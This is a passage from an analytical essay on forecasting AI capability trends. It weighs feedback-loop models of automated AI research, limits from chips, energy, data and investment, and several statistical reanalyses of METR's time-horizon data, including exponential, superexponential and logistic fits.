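This doesn't contradict the 45% that Lifland gave to exponential growth in 2025, because the two probabilities are for different questions. Exponential growth is the normal outcome while human effort grows steadily, so a forecaster can give it substantial weight for the years before AI takes over the research. For the years after, she can treat a range of r as close enough to exponential. If she picks 0.95 to 1.05, her prior is 28% subexponential, 9% roughly exponential and 63% superexponential. With β = 0.5 and an initial growth rate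 of 1 per year, the curves at the two ends of that range are about 25% below and 40% above the exponential after five years.

The equation puts no ceiling on A, so saturating growth also gets zero weight, and no data can change that. Davidson and Houlden include the distance to the effective limits of software as a separate parameter. A forecaster who leaves that parameter out rules out all saturating curves by her choice of equation, without stating a weight for them.

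### Adding up the feedback loops

In practice, AI progress feeds back into research in several ways at once. Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for combining them. They draw a diagram with arrows showing what influences what and assign each arrow an elasticity. To test whether A accelerates by itself, they multiply the elasticities along each loop that leads from A back to the speed at which A improves, then add the products. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1 and slows if it is below.

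Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, A directly affects its own improvement, with an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.5 if β is 0.5. The second runs through AI capabilities. Suppose a 1% increase in A makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% increase in capabilities speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3%. The second loop's elasticity is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the total is 1.1. If the speedup is 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the total is 0.9. The total minus 1 equals λ − β, so a total of 1.1 produces the accelerating curve in the table above and 0.9 produces the slowing one.

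The scale used for capabilities doesn't affect the result, which is useful because nobody has a natural unit for AI capability. A scale that doubles the first elasticity also halves the second, so their product stays the same.

Economic loops also contribute, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. When several stocks grow together, the exact test uses a matrix of elasticities, but under some simplifying assumptions it again becomes a sum, with the economic loops' contribution added to r from the software loops. If r is 0.8 and the economic loops contribute 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, although it would have slowed with the software loops alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach the same general conclusion that growth becomes explosive if technological and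 economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, so they might matter little in a forecast for the next few years.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives an example of a prior on feedback loops. It puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The chance that the three loops combined could sustain acceleration must be at least 80%, since adding loops can only help.

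The sum may change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which the sum is above 1 for a while and then falls. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use one unit of computing power, and AI might be able to improve only the second. Cutting the second process's computing use tenfold reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, but another tenfold cut reduces it only to 1.01. Gains also shrink when an algorithm is close to its limit, since code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

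Elasticities can also rise, because each improvement in AI may help researchers more than the last. An estimate of r from years when humans did the research is therefore uncertain evidence about years when AI does it. Someone who accepts the model could reasonably widen the prior on r for later years, and should be more cautious about predicting a singularity than the first few doublings.

### When AI can do only some of the research

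The simple model also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

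Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it with less computing power as interchangeable.

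How much each kind of progress helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. Tadepalli assumes σ is between 0 and 1, so tasks can partly make up for each other but all remain necessary.

The table applies his formula with σ = 0.5 to a company with 1,000 human researchers. AI labour is the number of human researchers whose work the company's AI could match on the tasks that AI can do.

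| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Total research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 92,000 |
| 99% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 900,000 | 841,000 |

If AI can still do only 90% of research tasks, making it 100 times more efficient raises research capacity about ninefold. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise capacity above 100,000, because 1,000 people would have to do the remaining tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly come to make up most of the total cost.

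Raising the share of tasks AI can do to 99% without improving efficiency doesn't increase research capacity here. AI can work on more of the research, but the chips can still do only as much work as 9,000 people. Capacity rises 84-fold only when both capability and efficiency improve.

In Tadepalli's model, A is a general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. With human researchers and chips fixed, growth accelerates by itself only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

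efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal the r of the simple model. The capability returns are higher when σ is higher, because abundant work on automated tasks then compensates better for scarce human work. The lower of the two ratios determines what happens in the long run. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and η = 1, the simple model has r = 1.2 and predicts acceleration. But if μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, the capability returns are only 0.72, and growth eventually slows.

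A forecaster who uses this model needs the probability that both conditions hold, which can't be higher than the probability of either. If she gives one condition 70% and the other 80%, the joint probability is between 50% and 70%, depending on how the two conditions are related. They are probably related, since λ and β appear in both ratios. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly than she expects, both conditions become easier to meet.

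Tadepalli's model also allows growth to accelerate without limit even though AI never reaches 100% of tasks. Aghion and colleagues found that automating a fixed fraction of tasks doesn't lead to explosive growth when tasks substitute poorly for each other. In Tadepalli's model, the human share keeps shrinking as A rises, so the forecast depends on how fast AI automates tasks rather than on whether it automates all of them.

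That assumption matters most when automation is nearly complete. If AI could do every task, the human bottleneck would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. But the capability condition would fail if AI could never do a few of the tasks, however quickly it had automated the others. Tadepalli says full automation would need a different model. His model also omits the computing power that experiments require, which could limit research even if both conditions were met.

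### From software efficiency to the measured trend

Forecasters don't observe A directly, and its definition varies. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability, whereas Tadepalli argues that the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Training and running models could become more efficient at different rates, so a value of r based on training may be wrong for the feedback loop.

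To connect his model to METR's chart, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do all research tasks up to its time horizon and none beyond it. He also assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of task length reduces the share of work in longer tasks by the same factor. For example, tasks longer than 16 hours might make up 20% of research work, tasks longer than 32 hours 10%, and tasks longer than 64 hours 5%. In that case, each doubling of the horizon automates half of the remaining work. Under these assumptions, the horizon is proportional to a power of A, so the horizon grows exponentially when A does, and if the growth of either accelerates, so does the growth of the other.

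The AI Futures Project's assumptions give a different result. With its median doubling factor of 0.92, and a first doubling that again takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute, an infinite horizon requires just under 4.2 orders of magnitude. If computing power is fixed and A follows the three curves in the first table, the horizon becomes infinite after about 6 years on the accelerating curve, 10 on the exponential and 16 on the slowing one. Under these assumptions, the horizon grows superexponentially even when r is below 1. A weight derived from r therefore applies to the shape of A, and the forecaster needs a second prior, on how A relates to the horizon, before applying that weight to METR's trend.

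The ECI is simpler in this respect, because Cunningham and colleagues, like the AI Futures Project, treat it as linear in the logarithm of effective compute. With computing power fixed, faster growth in A would therefore bend the ECI line upward. But they also consider an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results. Suppose the loops for A add up to 1.1, but each 1% increase in A lowers the elasticity of broader capabilities to A by 0.2%. The relevant total for those capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their growth slows while A accelerates.

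Better algorithms might also need more computing power to be useful. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which capabilities equal T times the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, further gains in A do nothing until T grows. With a fixed supply of chips, capabilities would stop growing at T², even if r were well above 1.

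## The case for giving weight to limits on data, energy, chips and investment

The supply of chips has grown so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. All the progress on METR's and Epoch AI's charts happened while developers were increasing their inputs at rates like this. A forecaster who extends the charts therefore assumes that inputs will keep growing as fast.

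The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the world economy, which ultimately has to pay for them, grows by a few percent. The case for giving prior weight to a slowdown is that these rates can't stay so far apart for long.

### Chips and investment

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than chip production partly because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been quadrupling every year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the two companies started at a combined 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's total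 grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, they would reach that share in three years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the chip industry.

The industry would then have to speed up, which would require much more spending. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year, so fourfold annual growth in computing power requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

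Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop suddenly, though. Suppose chip purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stops growing. Because each dollar still buys more performance every year, total computing power grows by 89% in the first year and 70% in the second, and its growth gradually falls towards 49% a year (ignoring chips that wear out). On these figures, growth in computing power at the leading companies could plausibly slow sometime between 2028 and 2030, from at least fourfold a year to between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold.

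Construction times could make the slowdown start sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data centre or its power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next. On the trend at the time, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

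There is little sign of this effect yet. The estimate started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects typically took one to two years.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is already in short supply, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA adds that data centres have become too expensive for technology companies to fund from their own balance sheets. The companies need outside investors, so construction now depends on market sentiment as well as manufacturing capacity.

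### Electricity

The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 for 2030, a figure held down by shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the agency's 2025 report, gives a wide range for 2035, from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

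To turn this into a limit on AI, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing each unit of electricity provides. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so its efficiency rose by about a third. Worldwide, AI computing power tripled that year while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, which suggests that efficiency doubled. Depending on which efficiency gain is closer to the truth, the IEA's projection would allow AI computing power to grow between 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

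At the upper end of that range, electricity would slow AI no more than chip production already does. The projection is also a central estimate, not a maximum. The IEA thinks consumption could be higher after 2030, once investment has relieved the current bottlenecks.

Single training runs are harder to supply because each needs so much power for one project. In *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Epoch AI projects that the largest will need 4–16 gigawatts by 2030, but doubts that the upper end is feasible. For comparison, the 93 purpose-built AI data centres that the IEA tracks will together have about 50 gigawatts when complete.

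### Training time and data

Part of the growth in training compute came from running chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. This is one of the mildest limits, though its timing is among the easier to estimate.

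Data once looked like the most urgent limit. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text written by humans, and that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that developers would find enough data for training runs 1,000 times larger than the largest at the time, by adding AI-generated and non-text data. It is now 2026, the earliest of the predicted dates, and the ECI is still rising in a straight line.

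A narrower shortage may remain, of problems whose solutions a computer can check. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much recent progress came from training on such problems. Performance may plateau in areas that lack them. That would limit how broad AI capabilities become, but might hardly show on a chart of software tasks or mathematics problems.

### How each limit changes the curve

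These limits do not all support the same curve family. Slower growth in an input usually lowers the trend's slope. For example, if spending stopped growing, only the hardware and algorithm factors in Genewein and colleagues' estimate (1.5 and 3) would remain once the stock of chips had adjusted. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about tenfold, and a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every six.

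This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If researchers need ever more computing power for experiments, algorithmic progress slows too. In the extreme case where it slows in proportion to computing power, the doubling time rises to about 13 months. In both cases, growth is exponential before and after the change and subexponential in between, with no ceiling.

A fixed stock can produce a ceiling. Ord gives the standard equation for logistic growth, where K is the ceiling:

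dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate is k · (1 − A/K). This rate is only 1% below its starting value when A is at 1% of the ceiling, 50% below at half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling. Among the inputs above, human-written text comes closest to a fixed stock, but it sets a ceiling only if developers can't replace it or use it more efficiently. People can build more chip factories and power plants, so slow construction lowers the slope of the trend rather than producing a logistic curve.

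A shortage can also weaken the feedback from AI to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running models as inputs that could become scarce while the others grow. Suppose the feedback loops add up to 1.1, just above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, and 0.6 of that comes from AI's contribution to research. If a shortage of computing power for experiments halves that contribution, the total falls to 0.8 and growth becomes subexponential. Starting at a growth rate of 1 per year, A would still grow without a ceiling, but it would grow 243-fold in ten years, compared with 22,026-fold under exponential growth.

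A forecaster who is confident that inputs will run short has good reason to put weight on subexponential growth, but only some of that weight should go on logistic curves.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a study with one author at METR, turned a forecast of computing power into a forecast of time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve according to the law of motion from economics, except that research effort consists entirely of computing power for experiments. Algorithmic efficiency then settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of experimental compute. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of the total, the result is

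growth rate of horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of computing power

where ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant in this model. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The researchers tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. On a log scale, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. They estimate that ε is about 0.45, which means that ten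 times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

The forecast bases future computing power on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. Growth continues at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than it would have. Delays are longer at higher reliability because those horizons are shorter today, so more of their growth has to happen after the slowdown.

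The delays grow if the returns to training compute fall as models get larger, and there are hints of this in the largest models. A one-week horizon at a 50% success rate would then arrive seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in the forecasting model makes less difference. If their number keeps growing while the growth rate of computing power halves, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

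Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption rules out an acceleration from software alone. They assume that experiments are the only research input, so adding automated researchers without adding chips would not speed up research. The study therefore shows how long the delays would be if computing power is the bottleneck, but it is not evidence that it is. That depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments, and estimates of this differ.

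Newer data also make the study's specific dates less credible. The study used a seven-month doubling time, but by November 2026 the figure was four months. Going from a 16-hour horizon to one month of work takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at the newer pace, so the 50% horizon would pass one month of work before OpenAI's projected slowdown began. Horizon growth also sped up without a matching increase in Epoch AI's long-run estimate of training compute growth, which suggests that horizons and compute are less tightly linked than the model implies. If the link holds from now on, the delays for horizons of several years would still be substantial.

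### Dates, heights and the logistic example

A limit usually bears on when growth might slow or how high it could go, and none of these estimates implies that the trend is slowing now. The weight a limit supports therefore depends on the period the forecast covers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that scarce inputs noticeably slow the trend by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance that they do so by the end of 2030. She should give this kind of slowdown a weight of 15% in a forecast that ends in 2027 and 60% in one that ends in 2030. Using 60% for both would overstate the chance she sees of a slowdown by the end of 2027.

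When the limit is a ceiling, its height matters just as much. Each curve in this table has a horizon of 16 hours today, and that horizon would double every four months if it were far below the ceiling.

| Ceiling (hours) | One year ago | Today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2.2 | 16 | 75 | 140 | 157 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 16 | 120 | 628 | 1,341 |
| 16,000 | 2.0 | 16 | 127 | 963 | 5,422 |
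| None | 2.0 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |

A year ago, even the curve with the lowest ceiling differed from the exponential by only about 10%. That gap is well within METR's error bars, so past data are barely enough to distinguish a ceiling of one work-month from no ceiling.

The data hardly favour one ceiling over another, so the posterior weights stay close to the prior weights. Suppose a forecaster spreads her prior for the ceiling evenly on a log scale between 160 and 16,000 hours. Her median ceiling is 1,600 hours, so her median forecast for three years from now is 1,341 hours. A second forecaster uses the same data and method but extends the range to 1.6 million hours. His median ceiling is 16,000 hours, and his median forecast is 5,422 hours. Both accept that growth will saturate. Their forecasts differ fourfold only because they chose different upper limits for the ceiling, which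 neither could have estimated from the trend.

To justify a low ceiling, a forecaster needs evidence about what causes it. The argument that "every exponential ends" supports a ceiling eventually, but it fits all the ceilings in the table equally well.

### Replies to the argument from limits

One reply is that better algorithms make scarce inputs go further. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as having more data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems could also learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Chips are going further too. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. But these gains will continue only if researchers keep finding better methods,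 and a shortage of computing power for experiments could make that harder.

Another reply is that AI can pay for its own growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculated that if AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify training runs on that scale. That growth would also outpace the 2.7-fold rise in spending needed to quadruple computing power. But after only a few years of tripling, revenue would be a large share of the world economy, and it could keep tripling only if the economy itself grew much faster.

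The investment limit is therefore less likely to bind if AI turns out to be very useful, so a forecaster should not treat the two as independent. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI greatly speeds up economic growth. She gives the investment limit a 20% chance of binding if it does and 90% if it doesn't, or 55% overall. The chance that growth speeds up and the limit doesn't bind is 50% × 80% = 40%. If she instead multiplied 50% by the overall 45% chance that the limit doesn't bind, she would get 22.5%, little more than half the correct weight on the fastest scenario.

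People who accept a ceiling may also reply that it is far above human level. Ord agrees that growth will probably saturate, but says this could happen at several levels. The limits of intelligence itself are presumably very high, but the best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall well short of them, and missing training data or flaws in the AI that started the process could stall growth even earlier. Being far below the physical limits therefore doesn't guarantee decades of further growth. These possibilities don't imply a ceiling near human performance either, so a forecaster who puts one there needs a separate reason.

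Whether there is a ceiling can depend on the measure. Suppose an AI makes serious mistakes at random, on average once every 10 hours of work. It completes about 90% of one-hour tasks. At one mistake every 100 hours it completes 99%, and at one every 1,000 hours it completes 99.9%. The time between mistakes can grow without limit even as the success rate levels off at 100%. Ord notes that METR's horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes, so a ceiling on benchmark scores doesn't imply a ceiling on the horizon.

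### Acceleration and saturation in one process

Ord also describes how a single process can produce almost every curve family in turn. His model depends on the generation time, the time AI takes to complete one feedback loop and contribute to a better successor. Continuous equations, like those economists use, leave it out. Ord shows that however much each loop improves AI, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he considers very unlikely. AI might improve the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

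For example, suppose each loop makes AI 20% more capable. The first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If this continued forever, infinitely many loops would fit into five years and the curve would have a singularity. Now suppose no loop can take less than a month. Growth is superexponential for about four years, during which capability rises 22-fold and the doubling time falls from about 20 months to under four. The loops then stop getting shorter, and growth continues exponentially at that faster rate. If capability also cannot exceed 1,000 times its starting level, growth stays close to exponential for about eight more months before it visibly slows and levels off.

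Ord puts a period of steady exponential growth from human research before all this. Fitting a curve to each period separately would give exponential growth, then superexponential, then exponential again, and finally logistic. Each curve would describe its own period correctly but not the whole process.

Standard curve families are poorly suited to growth that accelerates before reaching a limit. The growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall. If a forecaster's only curves with a ceiling are logistic, data from years when the growth rate rose will push the weight on those curves towards zero, and with it her probability that a ceiling exists. But acceleration far below a ceiling is not evidence against the ceiling. She can avoid this mistake by using a family that allows the growth rate to rise first and fall later, with one prior on the strength of the acceleration and another on the date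 or level at which it ends.

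## The case for letting the measured trend decide, and what the data can tell

A forecaster who accepts the argument for acceleration or for limits has to expect a bend in the trend that isn't yet clear on the charts. Some forecasters prefer to extend the measured trend and adjust it only slightly for theory.

### Hilton's 5% limit

Hilton put a number on this view in a post he wrote after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He called it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons or to similar recent measurements.

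He still thinks horizons will probably grow superexponentially one day, but he believes current measurements contain almost no information about this. He also accepts that the trend may be faster in the near future than in the recent past, so he would fit an exponential with wide error bars on its slope. He objects to measuring how quickly the trend has been getting steeper and then extrapolating that too. Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about the historical data.

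Hilton's main reason is that the recent steepening has an ordinary explanation. The newest models on METR's chart were reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers started with little computing power for this, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it uses about as much computing power as older kinds of training, it can grow only as fast as they do, and the trend should fall back towards its five-year slope. Another new technique could cause another bump, but the shape of one bump doesn't show how often bumps occur. The five-year trend is a better guide because it probably includes earlier bumps.

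He adds that a time horizon depends on so many things, from training methods to the choice of tasks, that its trend will fluctuate for reasons nobody identifies. In his view, AI's contribution to AI research was still too small to show on the chart. A straight line on the log scale already fitted well enough that he saw no reason to add a parameter. His own rule is to use the last year's trend to forecast one year ahead and the last five years' trend to forecast five years ahead.

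The explanation from reinforcement learning implies that growth will slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and also predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

### What the first year tested

The physicist titotal, a critic of the AI 2027 timelines model, thought METR's exponential had held up nearly a year after publication, whereas the superexponential growth in AI 2027 had not appeared.

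The numbers are less clear. METR (2026) estimated that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. The table shows what five curves would have predicted for those months, assuming no speed-up from automated research.

| Curve | Predicted rise in nine months |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 2.4-fold |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 4.0-fold |
| Superexponential, first doubling 4.5 months, d = 0.9 | 4.3-fold |
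| Exponential, doubling every 3.5 months | 5.9-fold |
| Superexponential, first doubling 3.5 months, d = 0.9 | 7.1-fold |

METR's long-run exponential, in the first row, gave a prediction that was too low by a factor of 2.5. The 3.5-month doubling time from the 2024–2025 data, which Hilton's rule would favour for a short forecast, gave a prediction that was almost exactly right. The third row, which uses the median values from the AI 2027 model, was also too low. Changing the slope moves the prediction far more than changing d from 1 to 0.9, so these nine months provide much more evidence about the slope than about the shape.

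AI 2027's record on other measures is mixed. thezvi thinks the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that AI's performance on real work at OpenAI is far behind it.

A forecast that relies on the trend can also go wrong quickly. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for questions that models answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's newest model was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and at least 8. The estimate is rough because the model scored near the test's maximum, but even its low end passed the 2028 figure more than a year early. A single jump like this could come from a superexponential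 trend, a new technique, or an exponential trend steeper than the forecasters had estimated.

### Moss's four shapes

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's task results to find out whether they favour any one shape. METR works in two stages, first estimating a horizon for each AI model and then drawing a line through the horizons. Moss estimated everything together using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students on questions of unequal difficulty. In its standard form, the chance p that AI model j succeeds at task i is given by

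log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ · (θⱼ − bᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Moss assumed that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, and added a random amount because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

He then modeled ability over time with four trend shapes. A straight line makes the horizon grow exponentially, a quadratic curve makes it grow superexponentially, a power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, and an S-curve has a ceiling. The analysis is Bayesian, so each shape produces a full range of forecasts.

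All four fitted about equally well. Moss scored each on how well it predicts single results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The score has sampling error, and he reads the gap as no real difference. The score is also a weak test of forecasting, because for almost every left-out result, the fit had used results from both older and newer AI models.

The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals.

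| Path of ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A forecaster who considers only the linear and quadratic paths gets an average date of April 2032 for a 125-year horizon if she puts 10% on the quadratic, and March 2030 if she puts 90% on it. She has no good reason, from the data, to move from one weight to the other. If she also puts 20% on the saturating path, her forecast includes a nearly 20% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

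Moss also tried a model with a finite-time singularity and gave the singularity date a prior. The posterior for the date hardly differed from that prior, so a singularity date from such a fit mostly reflects the prior.

Within the power-law family, the data favoured superexponential growth and gave subexponential growth little support. This does not rule out a later slowdown, because a power law can bend in only one direction, so past acceleration automatically counts against one. The S-curve, which can bend both ways, fitted as well as the others and predicted that progress would soon level off.

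Moss's intervals are probably too narrow, as he says himself, because he treated the human completion times as exact. He also did not check how sensitive the results are to his priors.

### Going back to 2019

Moss's main analysis used METR's newer dataset, which leaves out the oldest models. Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law that curves slightly upward would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data. The scores now differed by at most about 3 points, but the older models added a kink that no single smooth curve fits well. He would have liked to try two straight lines that meet around the release of the first reasoning model.

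A rough calculation shows that even seven years of data can leave the shape of the trend unsettled. If GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds (METR's data put it somewhere between half a second and 3 seconds) and the horizon in early 2026 was 12 hours, the horizon doubled about 14.4 times in seven years. That growth fits two straight lines on a log scale, with the horizon growing threefold a year until the end of 2023 and tenfold a year after that. It also fits one smooth superexponential curve with d = 0.95, whose doubling time shrinks from 8 months to 3.8.

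Both descriptions predict that the horizon will grow tenfold over the next year, to about 120 hours. After five years, the steeper straight line reaches about 600 work-years, while the smooth curve reaches millions. The record is also compatible with growth falling back to threefold a year, as Hilton's explanation of the bump suggests, which would put the horizon at about 1.5 work-years after five years.

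### A plateau that should already have begun

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani drew a different lesson from the rise of reasoning models. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), they fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. A logistic curve gains less each month after its inflection point. METR had found that such a fit puts that point far in the future, but theirs put it on 6 June 2025.

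Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the researchers minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm, and they acknowledge that the aims differ. Under their method, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute horizon, so a few recent models largely determine the curve.

Later measurements contradict this fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, so with four-month doublings the best horizon would have been just under two hours at the fit's inflection point in early June. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR later estimated almost 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 7 hours using only the tasks it keeps private. METR had switched to its larger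 task suite in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but an increase of that size is too small to explain the difference.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which has held up better. In it, an AI's horizon is the product of two factors, one for the base model and one for reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. The horizon's growth rate is the sum of the factors' growth rates, so a new factor can keep the horizon growing quickly while an older one levels off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

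People can soon test this model's prediction. After June 2026, the reasoning factor can at most double and the base factor has less than one doubling left, so the model allows horizons to rise less than fourfold. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would pass that limit in February 2027. The researchers say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

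Hilton and these three researchers broadly agree that a new technique gave progress a temporary boost. Hilton expects the old exponential to continue because techniques like this have kept arriving, whereas Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the next one. The horizon data include only one or two such events, so they provide little evidence about how often to expect more.

### What other measures add

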